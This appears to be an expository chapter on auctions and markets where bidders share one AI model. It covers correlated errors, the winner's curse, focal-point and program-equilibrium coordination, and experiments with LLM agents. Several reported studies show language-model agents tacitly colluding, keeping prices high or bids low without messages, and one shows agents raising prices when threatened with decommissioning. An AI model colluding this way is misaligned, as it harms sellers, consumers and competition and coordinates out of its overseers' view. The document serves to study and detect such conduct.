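Extra bidders hardly help when the correlation $r$ is high, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$. Begin and colleagues ran prediction markets with 5 to 40 copies of one model, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. Kohli's nine models had an effective number of 2.2.

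An average correlation can hide a cluster. Suppose five of ten bidders use one model and have error correlations of 0.9 with each other, while the other five are independent. The average correlation is only 0.2, and the formula gives 3.6. Kohli checks for clusters by dividing the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a measure of the strongest common pattern. The two methods gave similar results for the nine models, 2.18 and 2.16. For the ten bidders, the check gives 2.2 instead of 3.6, which is a reason to look at individual pairs.

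The formula applies to averages, but the price in an auction depends on the highest bids. If ten bidders' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. With a correlation of 0.77 between every pair, that falls to 0.74, about what two or three independent estimates would give. The bidders' private costs may also still differ. An auctioneer therefore can't estimate the price by assuming there are only 1.3 bidders.

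### Testing the bidders in a particular auction

The auctioneer should first ask each bidder which model, version and temperature its agent uses, and what data the agent consults. It should also ask about any bidding service or ready-made instructions from an outside supplier. It should keep the answers confidential, because they would help rivals predict one another's bids.

Disclosure won't reveal every link between bidders' models, since a firm that hires a bidding service may not know which model the service runs. Models can also be related without anyone saying so. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Asking every agent the same multiple-choice questions is an easy way to look for such pairs.

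Next, the auctioneer should have the agents bid on sample lots, drawing each agent's costs independently at random so that similar costs can't explain similar bids. Some lots should be past projects whose true conditions are now known, so that errors in the agents' estimates can be measured. Running each lot several times helps separate a model's consistent tendencies from random variation between runs. Rewording a tender without changing its substance shows whether the agents all react to something irrelevant.

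The number of lots needed depends on the smallest correlation that matters. Under the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection), it takes about 85 lots to detect a correlation of 0.3 between two agents and about 2,800 to detect one of 0.053. A bidder could behave well in the test and then change its agent's instructions, so the auctioneer should require bidders to use the same set-up in the real auction.

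Before calculating residuals, the analyst should control for what all the bidders could see, such as the lot's size, location and deadline, the reserve price, the number of bidders and the cost of materials. Jo and colleagues advise using theory to decide what the controls may explain away, then checking whether the result survives other reasonable choices. Their results also support including models from unrelated developers for comparison. Too many controls can hide the problem, because controlling for the model's own estimate of the rock removes the shared error from the residuals.

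Leaving out a common cause has the opposite effect. Suppose the price of steel accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two builders' bids, and the analyst ignores it. The bids will have a residual correlation of 0.2 even if the builders use unrelated models and have never spoken. Comparing same-model pairs with different-model pairs helps, because steel affects both. But copies of one model may respond to steel prices more similarly than different models do. In the bidding experiment, ignoring four of the six features widened the gap between the two kinds of pair from 0.059 to 0.087.

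The auctioneer can test directly whether the shared model causes the correlation by switching one bidder's agent to a different model on sample lots and keeping its instructions, costs and data the same. If the correlation falls by more than chance would explain, the shared model caused at least part of it.

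## Estimating the damage when bidders value the object with one model

An auctioneer who has measured how alike the bidders' errors are can work out roughly what the likeness does to the price. It helps to split each bidder's estimate into three parts:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true value} + \text{shared error} + \text{own error}.$$

The shared error comes from the model and is the same for every bidder. Each bidder's own error comes from its private data, its instructions and the randomness in the model's output. If the total error has a standard deviation of $s$ and any two bidders' errors have a correlation of $r$, the shared error has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{r}$ and each bidder's own error has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1-r}$.

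Only the own errors cause the winner's curse, because the shared error moves all the estimates up or down together.

Suppose four bidders compete in a second-price auction for an object worth 100 to each of them. Each naively bids its estimate of the value, and the errors in these estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate averages 110.3 and the second-highest, which sets the price, averages 103.0. The winner therefore loses 3.0 on average. The price has a standard deviation of 6.0.

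If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, which is in the range researchers have measured for models' factual estimates, the price averages 101.3. The winner's curse is therefore less than half as large, but the standard deviation of the price rises to 9.3. The shared error accounts for 92% of the variance in the price. The price falls below 90 about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% when the errors are independent.

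The seller's average revenue has barely changed in this example, because the model's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A real model may be biased. If it undervalues every lot of a certain kind by 10, the seller loses about 10 on each of them, and the losses don't average out over more auctions. The auctioneer can test for bias on sample lots whose true value is known. The average error shows the direction of the bias, and the covariance between two bidders' errors estimates the variance of the shared error.

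Bidders can't correct a shared error by comparing their estimates, which are all off by the same amount, so they need information from outside the model. Suppose the shared error is −10, so the price with four bidders averages 91.3. If a fifth bidder joins, knowing from its own survey that the object is worth 100, it wins 95% of the time and earns about 5.5 per auction before paying for the survey. The average price rises to about 94.5.

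### Correcting for the winner's curse

Milgrom and Weber show that a bidder in a second-price auction should allow for the winner's curse by bidding what the object would be worth if the strongest rival had the same estimate as the bidder.

In the example, if the bidders had no earlier idea of the object's value, each should take 5.4 off its estimate when errors are independent but only 2.4 when they have a correlation of 0.8. The results for several correlations are:

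| Correlation of errors | Average price, naive bids | Average price, corrected bids | Standard deviation of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103.0 | 97.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 102.1 | 98.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 101.3 | 98.9 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

With corrected bids, a shared model raises the seller's average revenue and cuts the winner's average profit from 2.4 to 1.1.

The correction works only if bidders know how much of their error is shared. If the true correlation is 0.8 but bidders subtract 5.4 because they believe their errors are independent, the price averages 96.0 instead of 98.9.

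More bidders don't make the price more accurate either. Milgrom and Weber report that the price in a first-price auction with many bidders and independent estimates can come very close to the object's true value, even if no bidder could estimate it well alone. When the bidders share an error, the price can at best come close to the true value plus that error, which in the example still has a standard deviation of 8.9.

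### Why correlation can help the seller

Milgrom and Weber's results depend on affiliation, which means, roughly, that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. The condition covers shared tastes and many cases in which the bidders' errors are correlated.

Affiliation helps the seller because it reduces what bidders gain from knowing things that others don't. When a bidder's estimate is high, its rivals' estimates tend to be high too, and their bids push up the price it pays.

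For the same reason, the seller should publish what it knows about the object. Milgrom and Weber prove that this raises the average price or leaves it unchanged in first-price, second-price and ascending auctions. Publishing only good news works less well, because bidders who know the policy treat silence as a bad sign. When bidders share a model, publishing has the further benefit that the seller's information can correct the model. If the seller's survey has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, combining it optimally with the model's answer reduces the standard deviation of the error from 8.9 for the model alone to 6.7.

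More correlation can also lower the price. In the baseline with five private values between 0 and 100, the seller receives 66.7 on average when the values are independent. If all five bidders always have the same value, the seller receives that full value, but it averages only 50, because the chance that at least one of the five has a high value is much lower.

### Betting on the correlation

In theory, a seller who knows exactly how the bidders' values are correlated can take the whole surplus. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gives conditions under which this works, and *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) fully characterises the cases in which it is possible.

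Suppose two bidders each have a value of 40 or 100, with equal probability, and their values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 100 earns 60 if its rival's value is 40 and nothing otherwise, so it earns 12 on average. A bidder with a value of 40 earns nothing. The seller receives 64 on average, while the higher of the two values averages 76.

The seller now adds an entry charge that depends on the rival's bid. A bidder pays 16 if its rival bids 100 and receives 4 if its rival bids 40. The two kinds of bidder expect to pay:

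- value 40: $0.2\times16-0.8\times4=0$
- value 100: $0.8\times16-0.2\times4=12$

The charge equals what each bidder expected to earn, and the seller's revenue rises to 76. Unlike the bet in Myerson's example, the charge doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid, so bidding truthfully is still the best strategy for anyone who takes part.

The scheme depends on the two kinds of bidder having different expectations about their rival, and the bets grow as those expectations converge. If the values match only 51% of the time, a bidder has to pay about 750 when its rival bids 100 and receives about 720 when its rival bids 40, for an object worth at most 100. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof by Jacques Robert that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or can't be made to bear large losses.

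The seller also has to know the correlation precisely. If it sets the charges for an 80% match but the true figure is 70%, a bidder with a value of 40 loses 2 per auction on average and should not take part. If the true figure is 90%, a bidder with a value of 100 loses 8. When bidders share a model, the figure could change whenever the developer releases a new version or one firm switches to another model. Bidders who collude on what they report can also win the bets at the seller's expense.

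Another problem is that a bidder's expectations may not reveal its value. In the example, anyone who expects an 80% chance of a high-value rival must have a value of 100. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) showed in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that whether full extraction is nearly always possible depends on assumptions about this link. Two firms with different values might ask the same model about their rivals and accept the same answer, and the seller then couldn't use bets about rivals to tell them apart. Amarante shows that full extraction can also fail if payments depend only on the bids, as they do in all the common formats, because bidders with the same value may have different expectations.

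Amarante reports that Crémer said he wouldn't sell anything this way and was puzzled about why. Crémer didn't think large bets were a good enough explanation, since sellers use first-price auctions even where correlation is high. Part of the answer may be that simpler rules can get most of the money. In Myerson's example, the seller earns 70 with the bets and 66.7 with the best auction in which the seller never pays a bidder, which has a reserve price of 100. In the example with values of 40 and 100, however, the seller would earn only 60 with that reserve price, less than with no reserve.

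### A test with advertising agents

Sheng and Guo designed an auction that uses correlation without making anyone bet. The seller uses the rivals' bids to revise its estimate of each advertiser's value, then bases the price on that estimate. In their example, the seller expects one advertiser to value a slot at 45 cents, give or take 13. When the rival bids 61, the estimate rises to 64.7, give or take 9.3. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won and the losers pay nothing, so an honest bidder never loses money. Because of this protection, the seller can't take the whole surplus.

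In the main test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini bid for two outdoor brands across 600 invented conversations, with 20 demand scenarios for each. The auctions earned the following on conversations that Sheng and Guo had held back from training:

| Auction | Revenue per slot (cents) |
|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 28.39 |
| Myerson's, treating values as independent | 34.66 |
| Second-price with a tuned reserve | 35.62 |
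| Lookahead, which uses the other bids to price the slot for the highest bidder | 35.67 |
| Neural network trained on past bids | 37.43 |
| Sheng and Guo's correlation-aware auction | 37.84 |

Most of the improvement over a plain second-price auction came from a good reserve price. Using the correlation added another 6%, and a neural network that saw only the bids achieved most of that gain. On 580 real search queries, the correlation-aware auction earned 4.7% more than an auction with a tuned reserve.

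When Sheng and Guo shuffled the bids to weaken their correlation, the correlation-aware auction clearly earned more than a tuned reserve only if the correlation stayed above about 0.3. The correlation varied with the agents' instructions, from 0.78 for agents told to judge to 0.06 for agents told to calculate. With the calculating agents, the correlation-aware auction earned 7% less than a tuned reserve.

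Bids could be highly correlated without reflecting good judgment. The agents whose bids had a correlation of 0.78 bid about the same for a user who was ready to buy as for one who only wanted information. The calculating agents bid nearly seven times as much for the ready buyer, although 80% of their bids were 10 cents or less on a scale that ran to 200.

The correlation also depended on information the agents shared. Sheng and Guo gave both brands' agents the same signal about the level of demand, which the seller couldn't see. In the main test, the two brands' bids on the same conversation had a correlation of 0.66. This fell to −0.01 once Sheng and Guo held the demand level fixed as well. The agents ran on one model and reacted alike to the signal, but their bids otherwise varied independently. Two different models might have reacted just as similarly, but the main test didn't test this.

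The simulation treats each agent's bid as the advertiser's true value, so it can't show what happens when the model's judgment is wrong. If the model overrated demand and every agent bid 10 cents too much, part of the excess would be counted as auction revenue. Real advertisers would eventually notice that the slots weren't worth the price.

### When firms prefer a less accurate shared model

So far we have assumed that bidders share a model by accident. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) asked in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* whether firms might choose similar models on purpose. They studied two firms that sell the same product at posted prices, not by auction. Each firm uses a model to predict whether a customer would pay the full price, and offers a fixed discount if the model predicts that the customer wouldn't.

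A firm that charges the full price risks losing the customer to a rival that offers the discount. If both firms use the same model, they make the same predictions, so neither undercuts the other. The disadvantage for the firms is that when one offers the discount, the other always does too.

Suppose three-quarters of customers would pay the full price, which earns a profit of 3, and the rest would pay only the discounted price, which earns 1. When the two firms' prices differ, a customer willing to pay either one buys from the dearer firm 10% of the time. If both firms' models are right 60% of the time, moving from independent errors to identical ones has these effects:

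- Customers willing to pay the full price find both firms charging it 60% of the time, up from 36%.
- Customers who need the discount find that neither firm offers it 40% of the time, up from 16%.

Jo and colleagues prove that consumers are always worse off as the models' errors become more correlated, if accuracy stays the same and both firms still find it best to follow the models' predictions.

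Whether the firms gain depends on how readily customers switch to the cheaper seller. Let $\theta$ be the share of customers who would pay the full price and $R$ the ratio of the full-price profit to the discounted profit. At equal accuracy, firms prefer correlated models if the chance that such a customer buys from the dearer firm is below

$$\frac{R\theta-1}{2\theta(R-1)},$$

which is 0.42 in the example. The actual chance there is 0.10, so the firms have profit to spare and would give up some accuracy to share a model. Each earns 0.90 per customer with a shared model that is right 60% of the time, but only 0.89 with separate models that are right 70% of the time. Jo and colleagues say the shared model would still be preferable to separate ones that are right 72% of the time, though their payoffs put the break-even point at about 71%.

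Neither firm wants to be the only one to leave this arrangement, because switching to the better model would expose it to undercutting. But when separate models are more accurate, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to use them, so the theory doesn't predict that firms will end up with the worse model.

Jo and colleagues also tried this with census data from California, with two firms using predictions of whether someone earned over $50,000 to decide who got the discount. Each firm could use a random forest, which was more accurate, or logistic regression, a simpler method whose errors were more alike across the two firms. Both firms earned more with logistic regression when the full price was much higher than the discounted one and customers were quick to switch. The prices and shopping behavior were assumed, not taken from data.

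In the auction example, by contrast, bidders who correct for the winner's curse earn less when they share an estimate. The results differ mainly because the firms in Jo and colleagues' paper can charge only two prices. A firm that could charge slightly less than the full price would win 90% of the customers willing to pay full price, instead of half. Auction bidders can usually outbid one another by similarly small amounts, which removes their profit if they all have the same estimate. The pricing result is therefore more relevant to auctions that allow only a few widely spaced bids, or to agents that stick to round numbers.

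## Judging whether copies of a model can coordinate without messages

Copies of one model might all bid the reserve price, or take turns winning, even if the firms using them have never spoken. This can last only if the copies arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages and no firm would gain by overruling its agent.

### Coordinating on a shared signal

Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players who can't talk may still coordinate by watching related random events. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two players each either hold back or push. A's payoff comes first:

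| | B holds back | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A pushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the players randomise independently, in equilibrium each holds back two-thirds of the time and earns 4.67 on average. Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player holds back, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only its own move. A player told to push knows that the other will hold back, so pushing earns 7 instead of 6. A player told to hold back knows that the other is equally likely to push or hold back, so obeying earns 4 on average and pushing earns 3.5. Neither player gains by disobeying its instruction, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each player earns 5 on average.

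Two copies of a model have no mediator, but they have the same weights (the numbers set by training) and receive the same public auction data. Suppose both copies arrive at the rule that the firm whose name comes first alphabetically should bid aggressively on even-numbered lots, and the other firm on odd-numbered ones. Each copy can then predict what the other will do without exchanging messages.

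This signal is weaker than the mediator's because both players see all of it. In chicken, alternating by lot number earns each player 4.5, which is less than they get by randomising independently. With a fully public signal, players can only choose among equilibria they already had. The mediator creates a new equilibrium by keeping a player who holds back unsure of what the other will do.

A public signal helps more when the main risk is that the players choose different options. In another of Aumann's examples, two players prefer different options but earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If they do, the player who prefers that option earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they follow a coin toss that both players see, each earns 1.5 on average, compared with 0.67 if they randomise separately.

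No signal can make players hold back if pushing earns them more whatever the others do. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both hold back and 1 each if both push. If only one pushes, that player earns 6 and the other earns nothing. They would average 3 each if a coin toss decided who pushed, but the player told to hold back could earn 1 instead of 0 by pushing too.

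### Why a signal cannot hold down the price in a single auction

A first-price auction has much the same problem. If a shared signal leads two bidders who value the item equally to bid well below that value, either can gain by bidding slightly more than the other.

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, proved that a shared signal can't bring the price below the second-highest value in any correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction whose bidders know one another's values. Suppose the lowest winning prices under a signal were below that value. One of the two bidders with the highest values would win at those prices no more than half the time. Whenever the signal led that bidder to bid so low, it could bid slightly more, pay almost nothing extra and win every time.

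The price can fall much further in a coarse equilibrium, where a bidder must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and a bidder that declines must choose a bid without it. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, describe a game in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3, but players who commit to a signal in advance earn 4.

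Feldman and colleagues construct the worst case for the seller from two bidders with the same value. If that value is 100, the two always submit the same bid, and each wins half the time. The probability that their bid is at most $x$ is

$$F(x)=\frac{100/e}{100-x}\qquad\text{for } 0\le x\le 100-\frac{100}{e},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The bid is zero 37% of the time, never exceeds 63.2 and averages 26.4. Each bidder earns 36.8 on average. A bidder who ignores the signal and always bids $x$ earns $(100-x)F(x)$, which is also 36.8, so it has no reason to leave. But a bidder who has seen a signal to bid zero can bid 1 and earn 99 instead of an average of 50. The arrangement therefore isn't a correlated equilibrium.

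The figure of 26.4% is the lowest possible for any number of bidders, but the minimum is much higher when several bidders have the same high value. With $n$ such bidders, the average price is at least $1-n/e^{\,n-1}$ of that value, or 59% for three bidders, 80% for four and 91% for five. Unequal values can also limit the seller's loss, as in an example with values of 1 and 2, where the price averages 0.91. The paper misprints one payoff in that example as 0.37 instead of 0.037, but the equilibrium holds.

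Which result applies depends on what a firm can do after its agent has seen the signal. If the firm can review and change each bid, the correlated equilibrium result applies. If it has handed its bidding to a service that keeps the signal private, it can only stay or leave, and the coarse equilibrium result fits better. A signal based on public data and a model that anyone can rent is harder to keep private, because a firm that leaves can still compute it and outbid the others. Feldman and colleagues also note that some natural learning procedures lead only to coarse equilibria, so software that learns to bid by trial and error might settle on low prices without a coordinating service.

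Both results apply to a single auction in which bidders know one another's values. Feldman and colleagues credit Lopomo, Marx and Sun with a similar theorem for symmetric bidders who have private information, and leave the asymmetric case open. The theorems do not cover repeated auctions, where the threat of later competition can deter a bidder from outbidding the others.

### Finding the same plan

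A game can have many equilibria, so players need a way to settle on one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they often use a focal point. The American Economic Association describes this as a solution that stands out as the natural answer even when people can't arrange it beforehand.

In his best-known example, Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, he recalled that many students in the 1950s chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. He was teaching at Yale, and students from New England often met their dates in New York, where their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Students he asked years later almost never gave that answer.

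A focal point depends on shared background, and copies of a model share all their training. In an auction, the reserve price, a round number or last year's winning bid might stand out to every copy. A focal point can help bidders find a plan, but they may still gain by departing from it. Experiments support Schelling's idea of focal points mostly in games where the players' interests don't conflict, whereas rival bidders each want to win.

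### When agents can check how alike they are

Bidders have less reason to defect if their rivals can detect the defection before bidding. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit computer programs that can read one another's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, because any change to the text makes the other program defect.

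The same trick works in a first-price auction. Suppose two bidders each value an object at 100 and the reserve price is 10. Each submits a program that bids 10 against an identical program and 100 against any other. They tie at 10, so each earns 45 on average. A bidder that submits a different program faces a bid of 100 and can't make a profit. Feldman and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a bidder can change its own bid without changing its rival's.

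Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hurt it. Competition also remains possible because, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, the original game's equilibria survive if the players submit programs that ignore each other.

If programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, differences in how they are written can stop them from cooperating. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such programs that defect against each other because one is in C++ and the other in Python. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) instead studies programs that simulate each other. Each program has a small chance of acting without running a simulation,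 which keeps the simulations from going on forever. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has language models read the other player's code and predict what it will do.

Agents may not need to read each other's code to cooperate if they can observe how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player submits a policy that cooperates only if the two policies appear to differ by less than that player's threshold. The difference each player observes is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

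If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and earn 3. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2. But the other player notices the gap and defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's payoff by 0.3. The first player is therefore better off keeping its threshold at 1.

Simple neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, but only after preliminary training. The experimenters first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random opponents, then let two networks adapt to each other. Of 28 such pairs, 26 ended up partly cooperating. Without the preliminary training, none of 26 pairs learned to cooperate.

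Coordinating this way requires an agent to know something about what its rival is running, which a bidder usually can't verify. A rival can falsely claim to use the same model. Even if the claim is true, a single instruction such as "always bid 1 above the reserve" would make the rival's agent defect. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, cooperation depends on whether the two policies make the present decision in a similar way, so sharing the same weights isn't enough.

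The information also has to be credible. A bidding service that acts for several rivals could supply it, because it knows both the model and the instructions. An auctioneer who published which models the bidders use would supply part of it, which is another reason to keep those disclosures confidential.

Some philosophers argue that an agent facing an exact copy should cooperate because the copy will make the same choice. Others say it should defect, since its choice doesn't cause the copy's. The work on programs and similarity avoids this dispute by studying which policy a firm would want to submit.

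### An experiment with copies and people

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model coordinate when they can't communicate. They gave 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a color or a letter of the alphabet. In the first version, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and in the third, for giving a different one. Each person did one version, and each model did each task 50 times in every version.

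The results show how often two answers to the same question matched:

| Version | Two people | Two copies of one model | Mixed pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models adjusted their answers to the task. They chose 1 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 78.8% of the time when they had to match. They matched less often when rewarded for differing, but copies of the same model still gave the same answer more than six times as often as people did.

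When copies were rewarded for giving different answers, how often they matched varied widely by model. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time, and copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time. The ten reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, averaged 17%, and the other six averaged 44%. When rewarded for matching, the two groups did about equally well, with the reasoning models at 71% and the others at 76%. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, and newer reasoning models may be even better at giving different answers.

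Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Matching rose by 1.7 percentage points when models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2.0 when they were rewarded for differing. The models' written reasoning did change, and they discussed randomising more when they had to differ. These games don't test whether a model would sacrifice its own interests to cooperate with a copy, because both players always have the same goal.

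Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum made copies match less often in all three versions, and lowering it to its minimum made them match more often. Even at the maximum, models were better than people at matching and worse at differing. Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas with the ages, jobs and other characteristics of people in the study. The personas brought the models' results closer to the human ones, but people were still much better at differing. Across all pairs of models, personas made matching harder without making differing easier.

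Having each copy list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random helped more, reducing matches to 12%. The rate fell to 4% when one copy used this procedure and the other had only been told to differ. The models could therefore have done better in the main experiment, since they could produce many valid answers and randomise to some extent.

### What this suggests about bidding

The participants chose words and numbers rather than bids, so applying these results to auctions is an inference. The results suggest that copies would find it easier to bid alike than to take turns. In McAfee and McMillan's lottery, they would only need to bid alike, since every copy would bid the reserve price.

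Taking turns requires one copy to bid while the others stay out. If the copies have identical inputs and their output involves no randomness, they all bid or all stay out. Randomising only partly solves this. If five copies each bid independently with probability 1/5, exactly one bids 41% of the time, and none bid 33% of the time.

Real bidders have different names, costs and past wins, which copies of a model could use to tell themselves apart. They could all follow a rule such as "the firm that has waited longest bids next" if they know who won earlier auctions. Settling on that rule requires them to make the same choice, which copies are good at. The 27% figure may therefore overstate how hard it would be for copies to take turns winning.

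The 72% figure, however, does not show whether copies would stick to a low price. In the word games, a player who expected a match had no reason to change its answer, but a bidder would have an incentive to outbid its rivals. Experiments with repeated markets are a better test of whether agents resist that incentive.

An auctioneer can run a simpler check on sample lots by telling the agents in half of the runs that their rivals use the same model, and changing nothing else. If the agents bid less competitively in those runs, believing that they face copies is enough to reduce competition.

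## Comparing markets with one model and markets with several

Researchers have had language-model agents trade for many rounds to test whether they hold back from outbidding or undercutting one another. Such an experiment needs a competitive benchmark, the price that would result if every agent pursued only its own profit in the current round. It also matters whether the agents can exchange messages. Only running the same market with different models can show whether high prices result from sharing a model.

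### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself but couldn't message its rival, and it wasn't told that the rival was a machine.

Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92. Agents whose instructions stressed long-run profit earned close to the monopoly profit. When the instructions added that undercutting usually increases sales, agents still charged 1.69 on average. The high prices were partly a response to the risk of a price war. When the experimenters replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by about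 5% of the monopoly markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

Fish and colleagues also ran a repeated first-price auction with two GPT-4 bidders who valued the item equally. After each auction, the bidders learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. When one clause in the instructions reminded the bidders that higher bids win more often, they came close to this, each earning 0.6% of the item's value per auction. With that clause changed to a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned 11.5%. The seller therefore received about 99% of the item's value in the first case and 77% in the second.

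These experiments show that copies of a model can keep competition down without exchanging messages, but not that sharing a model is the reason. Fish and colleagues did not pair different models, but in one pricing test they gave the two agents different instructions, and both still charged more than the competitive price.

### More bidders, and bidders who can talk

In a Dutch auction, the price moves step by step until someone accepts it. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) studied repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform pays the price to the bidder, so bidders gain if they all hold out for more. The agents bidding couldn't communicate. With few bidders, prices settled above the competitive level, but they returned to it as the number of bidders grew.

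Tolety derives a threshold for when such collusion can last. A simplified calculation, which is not Tolety's own formula, shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose $n$ bidders share a gain $G$ equally by holding out. A bidder who accepts slightly early takes almost all of $G$ once, and competition then leaves everyone with nothing. If a bidder values profit in the next auction at $\delta$ times the same profit today, holding out pays when

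$$\frac{G}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Two bidders need a $\delta$ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat makes a difference. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and they trade when a bid meets an asking price. Five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100. The paper uses the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. But any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand in this market, so an average slightly above $90 is weak evidence of collusion.

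GPT-4.1 sellers who could message one another sold at $90.52 on average, compared with $87.71 for sellers who couldn't, and their written reasoning showed more signs of coordination. Yet they earned less in total over the 30 rounds, $451 against $613, because they asked for too much and lost many sales. Those figures imply that they made only about 43 of the 150 possible trades, while the sellers without chat made about 80.

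The same experiment included a mixed market, with chat allowed. Sellers all running GPT-4.1 got $91.44 on average, sellers all running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got $88.63, and a group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers got $89.37. The margins of error overlap, so the mixed group's result may be just an average of the two models' results. Instructions had a larger effect. When Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with thin margins, the average price rose to $96.26.

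### How one adviser can raise two sellers' prices

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, offer a theory of how a shared model could cause high prices. Two sellers ask the same model each round whether to charge a high or a low price, and they follow its advice. In one of their examples, a seller's profits are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
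| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Two sellers who decided for themselves would therefore both charge the low price and earn 2 each.

Two numbers describe the model. Its propensity is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round, and the mode is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity, $\rho$, is the probability that the advice to a seller matches the mode, independently for each seller. The developer periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. If high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, the propensity goes up.

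Suppose the propensity is 1/2. The two sellers then get the same advice with probability $q=\rho^2+(1-\rho)^2$, and their average profits are:

- after high-price advice: $3q+1.5(1-q)$
- after low-price advice: $2q+3.5(1-q)$

High-price advice earns more when $q$ is above 2/3, which requires an output fidelity above 0.789. In general, if two high prices earn each seller $2r$ instead of 3, and the other profits change to match, the critical level is

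$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}.$$

Below this level, retraining always drives the propensity to zero. Above it, high prices can sustain themselves.

High-price advice looks profitable only because the rival has usually received it too. A seller who ignored it and charged the low price would still earn 0.5 more. The high prices therefore aren't an equilibrium between the sellers and last only while both follow the advice. Cao and Hu argue that overriding an automated system is costly and treat occasional overrides as lower fidelity.

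Firms usually want consistent advice on prices, so they set the sampling temperature low, which raises fidelity. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model's propensity tends towards 0.846 if it starts above 0.154, and each seller then charges the high price about 74% of the time. If the propensity starts lower, it drifts to zero, because a seller told to charge the high price is usually the only one doing so.

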